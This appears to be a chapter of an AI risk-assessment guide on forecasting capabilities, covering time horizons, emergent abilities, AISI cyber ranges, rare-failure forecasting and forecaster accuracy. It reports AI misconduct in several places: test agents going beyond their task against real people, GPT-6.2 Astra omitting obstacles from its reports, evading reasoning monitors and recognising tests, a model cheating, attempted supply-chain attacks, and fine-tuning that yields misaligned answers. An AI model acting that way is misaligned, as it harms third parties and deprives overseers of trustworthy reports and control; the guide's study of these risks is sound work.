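In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and agents with little elicitation would score 54%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was probably about six points too high. The lower figure is harder to check, because companies usually publish results from well-tuned agents.

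The forecast was too high, which is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too cautious, as it ignored inference compute. Progress on a benchmark may slow near the top, where faulty or ambiguous problems make up more of what is left. An S-curve that rises to 100% does not allow for such problems.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, missed by more on the same benchmark. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that it required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another commenter read its curve for the 80% time horizon as reaching four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the scenario. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes that November seemed to prove the commenter right. But Mythos Preview reached about four hours in April 2026, roughly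 four months behind the curve.

Forecasts can also underestimate how fast capabilities will grow. Researchers measured how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters because developers monitor models partly by reading that reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

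These cases are too few to show that trend forecasts generally err in the same direction. The benchmark forecasts were off by up to ten points, while the time-horizon forecasts were off by months or years. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far off a forecast can be, but time horizons have no upper limit.

### From test tasks to real work

Even an accurate forecast of METR's time horizon would only cover the kind of task METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR agrees with much of this. It adds that the professionals it timed lacked the background knowledge that people doing the same work in their own jobs would have, so its human times are probably too long.

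Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks that the company's staff gave them.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours for this work. On METR's tasks it was about 40 hours, more than ten times as long. For 80% success, Naam, an investor, calculates horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from the Epoch index were about 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The 16 minutes is approximate because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for vague assignments and broken tools, but no plausible adjustment would eliminate a 33-fold difference.

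The two sources disagree more about how long a task agents can complete than about how fast that length is growing. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length for any given success rate in that range therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, which fits these results if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned which ones to give to agents.

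The gap is widest for work that a computer cannot score. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and according to Faisal, its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use. A year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". An assessor cannot calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, and so has no trend to extend for this kind of work.

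### Fitting a trend and reporting it

Before using a trend, the assessor should set aside the most recent results and check whether the older ones predict them. METR's original study (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allows a fair test because it came out before the models whose results it would be used to predict. It measured a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024.

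| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes (3 to 12 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |

The seven-month forecast falls below both error ranges, and the four-month forecast falls within them. But METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5, on the old task set, had a range of about 2 to 21 hours, so an assessor in December 2025 could not have rejected the seven-month trend from that model alone. The evidence against it became clear only in January and February, after the international report's cut-off.

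The assessor should then fit several types of curve. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply. A curve that levels off is almost impossible to fit before the levelling begins, because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings, so its absence from the fitted curves is no evidence that growth will continue. The assessor should also try several starting dates, since changing the date changed METR's doubling time from 196 days to 89.

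When fitting a trend, the assessor should leave out results from a task set that has become too easy, or include them only as lower limits. The success rate, the task set and the rule on cheating should stay the same throughout. Where METR has changed its tasks, the safest way to see how much of an increase comes from the change is to compare results for models it tested on both sets.

The table shows how a range might look, starting from 40 hours at 50% success in September 2026 and using METR's three doubling times.

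| Doubling time | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 4 working weeks | 13 working weeks |
| 131 days | 7 working weeks | 48 working weeks |
| 89 days | 17 working weeks | Nearly 6 working years |

After one year the highest figure is almost five times the lowest, and after two years it is over twenty times. A one-year forecast is therefore far more useful than a forecast for 2030. The table also treats the 40-hour figure as exact. If the error were as large as it was for Opus 4.6, the range for 2027 would run from one and a half working weeks to nearly two years, although reaching either end would take two unlikely errors in the same direction. Progress could also stall, as it did between the two versions of GPT-4 in 2023, in which case the figure would stay at about one working week.

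In the assessment, the assessor could write: "On self-contained software tasks with checkable results, we expect the best models to have a 50% time horizon of 4 to 17 working weeks by September 2027 if growth stays within the rates measured since 2019. On ordinary research work, the horizon may be a tenth as long or less."

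## Sudden abilities, rare failures and other things that trends miss

Forecasters could extend the trend in METR's time horizons because the horizons had already been rising for years. Sometimes there is no trend to extend, because every model scores zero on a task until one succeeds. Trends in ability are also little help in predicting failures too rare to appear in a test, how a future model will tend to behave, or how much harm will follow.

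### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted the ability. On short arithmetic problems, for instance, the scores of GPT-3 versions stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply.

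Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most such jumps come from the scoring rule. The arithmetic test gave credit only if every digit was right. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by how close each came to the correct one, the improvement was smooth. More than 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

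The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of 50.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would need about 70,000 attempts to complete a 50-step task once, so an ordinary test would show no successes. At 90%, the model would probably succeed once or not at all in 100 attempts. At 99%, it would finish most of the time. Real steps are not independent, since an agent can notice a mistake and go back. This makes the jump in success easier to reach. If a model at 90% learns to catch and fix half its errors, it moves to 95% and its success rate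 on the whole task rises 15-fold.

Later work suggests that scoring does not fully explain sudden jumps in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training error instead of their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until the error fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning a small model on a task brings the ability out earlier, which gives forecasters something to measure before the jump. In the best cases, the method could predict the abilities of models trained with up to four times as much compute. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that is about a year's warning or less.

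A sudden jump in completed tasks can be dangerous even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. An attacker who gets 49 of 50 steps right has usually achieved nothing, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects harm. The smooth measure is useful for forecasting. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its error rate halves every six months, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 8% to 28% to 53% within a year. An assessor who recorded only completed attacks would have had very little evidence at the start of that year that this rise was coming.

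### A hardened network falls

The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The best completion rate therefore rose from zero to 30%, while the best average step count rose by a little more than a third.

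AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separately administered sets of Windows systems, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts on a computer connected to the network but has no login details. It has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, and gets no hints.

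According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 of 12. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 76%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

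Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A badly configured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has access. However, better agent software or a larger budget might have improved the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

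Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The institute had been raising its forecasts of cyber ability throughout the year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, but progress still exceeded them.

The change looks less abrupt in results from the security company Irregular, which tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on larger sets of tasks. The table combines AISI's result with figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

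| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware), easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

Zero Energy is a single task repeated a dozen times, and a single task can only go from failure to success. Across many tasks, Astra succeeds roughly two to four times as often as Sol, which is a large gain for one generation, but Sol could already solve some of them. The two zeros in the elite row resemble what an assessor would have seen on Zero Energy before Astra, and an assessor can't tell from them whether the next model will solve none of those tasks or half of them.

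A related trend did give some warning. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The strongest models since then have improved even faster. Anyone following that trend would have expected models to be better at hacking by the autumn, but could not have predicted that this particular network would be compromised.

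Such an ability can also appear without the developer aiming for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. An assessor who asks only what a company is training its next model to do could miss that skill.

### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan its moves. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%.

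ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up in September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. Extending the March results in a straight line would have predicted almost no progress, and no other curve would have been much better, because the March scores were so close to zero that they hardly differed between models.

This score is an average over many games, so it could have risen gradually as models solved one game after another. One plausible reason it didn't is that nearly all the games require a model to infer rules from its own experiments, so a model that becomes able to do this will improve at most of them at once. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of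 levels.

The score depends heavily on the set-up. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In another, adapted to the developer's software, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 62.7% to 99.9%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted set-up. GPT-6 Astra itself was the same in both set-ups, so a model's score can also jump after release.

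While models still score zero on a task, an assessor needs other measures that are above zero to forecast a jump, such as steps completed, success on easier versions of the task, or results after fine-tuning. If those are all zero too, the ability could arrive with any of the next few models, and past scores can't be used to predict which.

### Failures too rare for a test

Even if nobody improves a model, it can do things in use that it never did in testing, because people use it far more than they test it. Suppose it does something dangerous once in a million uses, on average. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 tests is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000, or about 1%. In a billion uses, it should happen about 1,000 times.

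A behaviour that never appears in testing can still occur in use. If it is absent from n independent tests, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300,000 cases in a billion uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. An ordinary test asks the model each question once and records whether the answer was harmful. This method estimates the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer, either by asking it many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. A question that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 almost always passes an ordinary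 test, but this method can measure its 0.01% probability of producing a harmful answer.

Most of the risk usually lies with the few questions that have the highest probabilities, and the more questions people ask, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a pattern:

−log p(n) = K·n^(−d)

Here p(n) is the probability that a question ranking in the top 1/n produces the harmful answer, which is roughly the probability to expect from the worst of n questions. K and d are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate things like the highest flood in a century from shorter records.

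Suppose 1,000 test questions give the first two rows of the following table. From the first row to the second, the number of questions grows tenfold and −log p (in base 10) falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecasts assume that −log p falls by another third with each of the next two tenfold increases.

| Number of questions | Probability for the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
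| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 questions has a 0.005% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is over 99%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

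They also applied it to misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 instructions setting up a model as an assistant in medicine, sales and other fields, then gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Where the test set contained no case above 50%, they were off by 14 points. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it has real tools.

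The forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far. The method also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of question as the testers, but attackers change their approach when one fails. Long agent tasks are also expensive to test. At $168 a run, 10,000 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million.

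Above all, the forecast concerns one model used more often. A new model has new probabilities, and the assessor has to measure them again.

### Why conduct does not follow ability

Propensity, or how a model tends to behave, also changes between generations, but not in a steady direction. Developers want each model to be more capable than the last, and more compute reliably helps. Behavior, however, depends on choices about data and rewards that can change from one training run to the next.

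A small change to a model can cause failures that trends in its abilities would not predict. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a set of unrelated questions, the resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave almost none.

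New capabilities also give a model options that earlier models lacked. A model that cannot break into a computer will leave other people's computers alone whatever its inclinations, and testers cannot tell this inability apart from restraint. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, and gave the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The same models would have looked better behaved if they had been offline from the start. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring.

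Weak systems may also behave well because they expect people to catch them if they don't. This incentive fades as models get better at recognising tests and hiding their reasoning. How much this matters in practice is uncertain.

But some more capable models reportedly behave better than their predecessors. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its new models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. In 2026, after METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI attributed this to changes throughout training, from the data to the grading of answers.

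The later evidence on Astra is mixed. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post by Gooding, reports that independent tests did catch the model going beyond its task. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to trust.

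The results from these two years include both improvements and setbacks, come from different companies using different tests, and don't form a trend in either direction. They do show that developers can improve how their models behave when they work on it. More capable models therefore don't necessarily behave worse, but it would also be wrong to assume that the next model will behave as well as this one.

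A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still cause more harm. Suppose the hypothetical model Heron tries something unauthorised in 10 of every 1,000 sessions and succeeds in 5% of those attempts, causing 0.5 harmful events per 1,000 sessions. Its successor tries in only 4 of every 1,000 sessions but succeeds 60% of the time, causing 2.4 harmful events, almost five times as many. An assessor can project the success rate from a trend in ability. It is safer to calculate the harm under several assumptions about the rate of attempts, including that it rises, and to measure the new model's conduct in a closed environment with its new powers switched on.

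### From ability to harm

Whether a model that can take over a network causes a company to lose its data depends on the choices of many people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modelling as two tasks: mapping the paths from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s by breaking an accident down into smaller failures with known probabilities. The approach works less well for AI because it relies on being able to list in advance the ways a system might fail.

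A simple version for a cyberattack multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of getting through each stage. The percentages here are invented, and each row assumes 1,000 attempts a year.

| Case | Gets a model without safeguards | Gets into the network | Takes it over | Finishes before defenders respond | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.15 |
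| Newer model | 5% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Newer model, faster defenders | 5% | 20% | 90% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Newer model with open weights | 100% | 20% | 90% | 30% | 54 |

Zero Energy measures only the takeover stage. The jump there increases successful attacks 18-fold, which is serious, but releasing a model of the same ability with open weights increases them another 20-fold. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable cyber ability in 2027.

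The table treats the stages as independent, but they probably aren't. A model that is good at taking over a network is likely to be good at getting in and working fast too. To address this, Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, a method for calculating with probabilities that depend on one another. But the method needs many estimates from experts, who find it hard to give good ones. The list of paths is also likely to be incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends so much on its tools and prompts. It also finds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

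Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same distinction between ability and harm after the Zero Energy result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test could therefore understate the danger to organisations with weak defences.

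Many organisations are in that position. About 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account, according to the NCSC annual report described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Attackers did not need Astra's skill for these, but AI lets them search for such openings faster and more cheaply. In the table's terms, AI raises the number of attempts, which no cyber range measures.

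Attempted AI-assisted attacks seem to be rising. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro, and one attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits. Some of the increase may come from victims who now look for signs of AI but wouldn't have in the spring. The reports also don't show whether attackers were using stronger models or more of them had started using existing ones.

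## Asking forecasters, and how their forecasts have fared

Assessors can't estimate the chance that someone will start an epidemic with AI's help by extending past trends, because there are no known cases. For questions like this, they collect judgements from people and, since 2025, from AI systems. Forecasters can also account for things that a fitted curve leaves out, such as a new law or a shortage of chips. Their forecasts about AI have included large errors in both directions.

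### How assessors collect and score judgements

Expert surveys ask people who work on the subject. In the Delphi method, experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers, which limits the pressure to conform. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round Delphi survey held in late 2025. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts took part.

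In a forecasting tournament, organisers ask many questions with fixed closing dates and score the answers. They call people with outstanding records superforecasters. Prediction platforms collect forecasts continuously. Some, such as Metaculus, combine their users' estimates, while Polymarket users trade contracts whose price serves as a probability. An AI forecaster is a program built on language models. One, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the estimates of several models.

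For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and answering 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. The superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts 0.84. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007.

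One such miss proves little. If superforecasters correctly give each of many separate events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 will still happen. Several misses in the same direction are better evidence that something is wrong with the forecasts.

### Early forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest on the platform Hypermind, which pays professional forecasters for accuracy. They asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's 2022 review, *AI forecasting one year in*, gives the first results.

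| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The miss is partly excusable because the 50.3% MATH result came out on the day the question closed, and the forecast would have looked much better if the question had closed a day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

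Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at the 66th. So although forecasters did badly in the year when the pace changed, they can adjust to a faster pace once they have seen it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. On the olympiad and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

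The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply expect all technology to move slowly. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

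Across all 38 questions, the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. An assessor with a usable trend should therefore show it to the forecasters and ask them why the outcome would differ from it.

### A danger dated years too late

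*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about AI and epidemics. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

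On the underlying test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Participants in the forecasting study knew a great deal about biology but misjudged how close existing AI was to the best virologists.

This error also affects the forecast of harm. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI had already done so when the study came out, so the experts' 1.5% estimate applied rather than the 0.3%.

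Conditional questions like this one can also help policymakers compare precautions. In a scenario where AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Nobody has tested these estimates of harm against outcomes.

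### Where progress was slower than forecast

The website AI Digest ran a forecasting survey at the end of 2024, and 421 people entered. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
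|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

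Participants expected too much progress on SWE-Bench Verified. Faulty test problems may not explain this, because Epoch AI cites an error rate of only 5–10% and found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems. Participants also overestimated public concern. Some had expected it to surge because of job losses, which did not happen that year.

Participants' forecasts of danger were too low for hacking and biology. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who came third in the survey, reports on the blog Planned Obsolescence having forecast somewhat too high on benchmarks and far too low on revenue. Moving all AI forecasts in one direction therefore would not correct them.

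The FrontierMath result also helps check the forecasts quoted in the 2026 edition of the international report, which were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Scores rose from 24%, o3's result in December 2024, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. At that rate, they would pass 55% around November 2026 and 75% in early 2028. The first forecast is close to this linear trend, while the second implies that progress will slow. A slowdown looks unlikely because AI proved dozens of specialised theorems in 2026, as Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

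In mid-January, Cotra forecast software time horizons for 2026, and by early March found the forecast clearly too conservative, according to the same Planned Obsolescence post. The benchmark forecasts for 2025 had erred in the opposite direction.

### The British look-ahead to 2025

Governments also make forecasts, and the date of one has now passed. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, published in 2023, tied words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, so several of its forecasts can be graded.

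| Possible development by 2025 | Official judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen; the best open-weight models still trail in late 2026 |
| AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Probably did not happen; a model first took over AISI's small test network in April 2026 |
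| Criminals' use of AI makes fraud and sexual images of children more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (80–90%) | Largely happened; harm from AI-assisted fraud and fake intimate images is well documented |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certain (95–100%) | Too vague to fail |

Officials did well on these points. But the hacking forecast held by a margin of only a few months, and anyone who took it as a lasting limit would have been wrong by spring 2026. "Fully automate" also has no definition, so the result is open to dispute.

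Other expectations came without a probability. Officials wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, which is consistent with almost any outcome. They also wrote that it was unclear whether better models would bring much better practical applications by 2025. The three AI companies' combined revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year.

The clearest underestimate was in biology. Officials expected AI to help people assemble knowledge about weapons, but listed tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks leave out, among the barriers that would persist. They added that these barriers were falling and that AI might speed this up. By April 2025, o3 was outperforming most virologists on a test of this kind of practical troubleshooting. The test does not measure the separate barrier of obtaining materials and equipment.

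The list of the most significant risks also has no entry for a model that deceives its testers or acts outside its instructions. Officials discussed loss of control in the longer paper that this one was annexed to. But someone who read only the annex, whose forecasts ran to 2025, would have had no reason to look for early signs of these problems. In some tests that year, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outputs already included remarks that it was being tested.

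### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes its forecasts often enough for outsiders to track how its views change. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates, by which they gave a 50% chance of this happening, were later.

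The table shows median forecasts from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong tournament record, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

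| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

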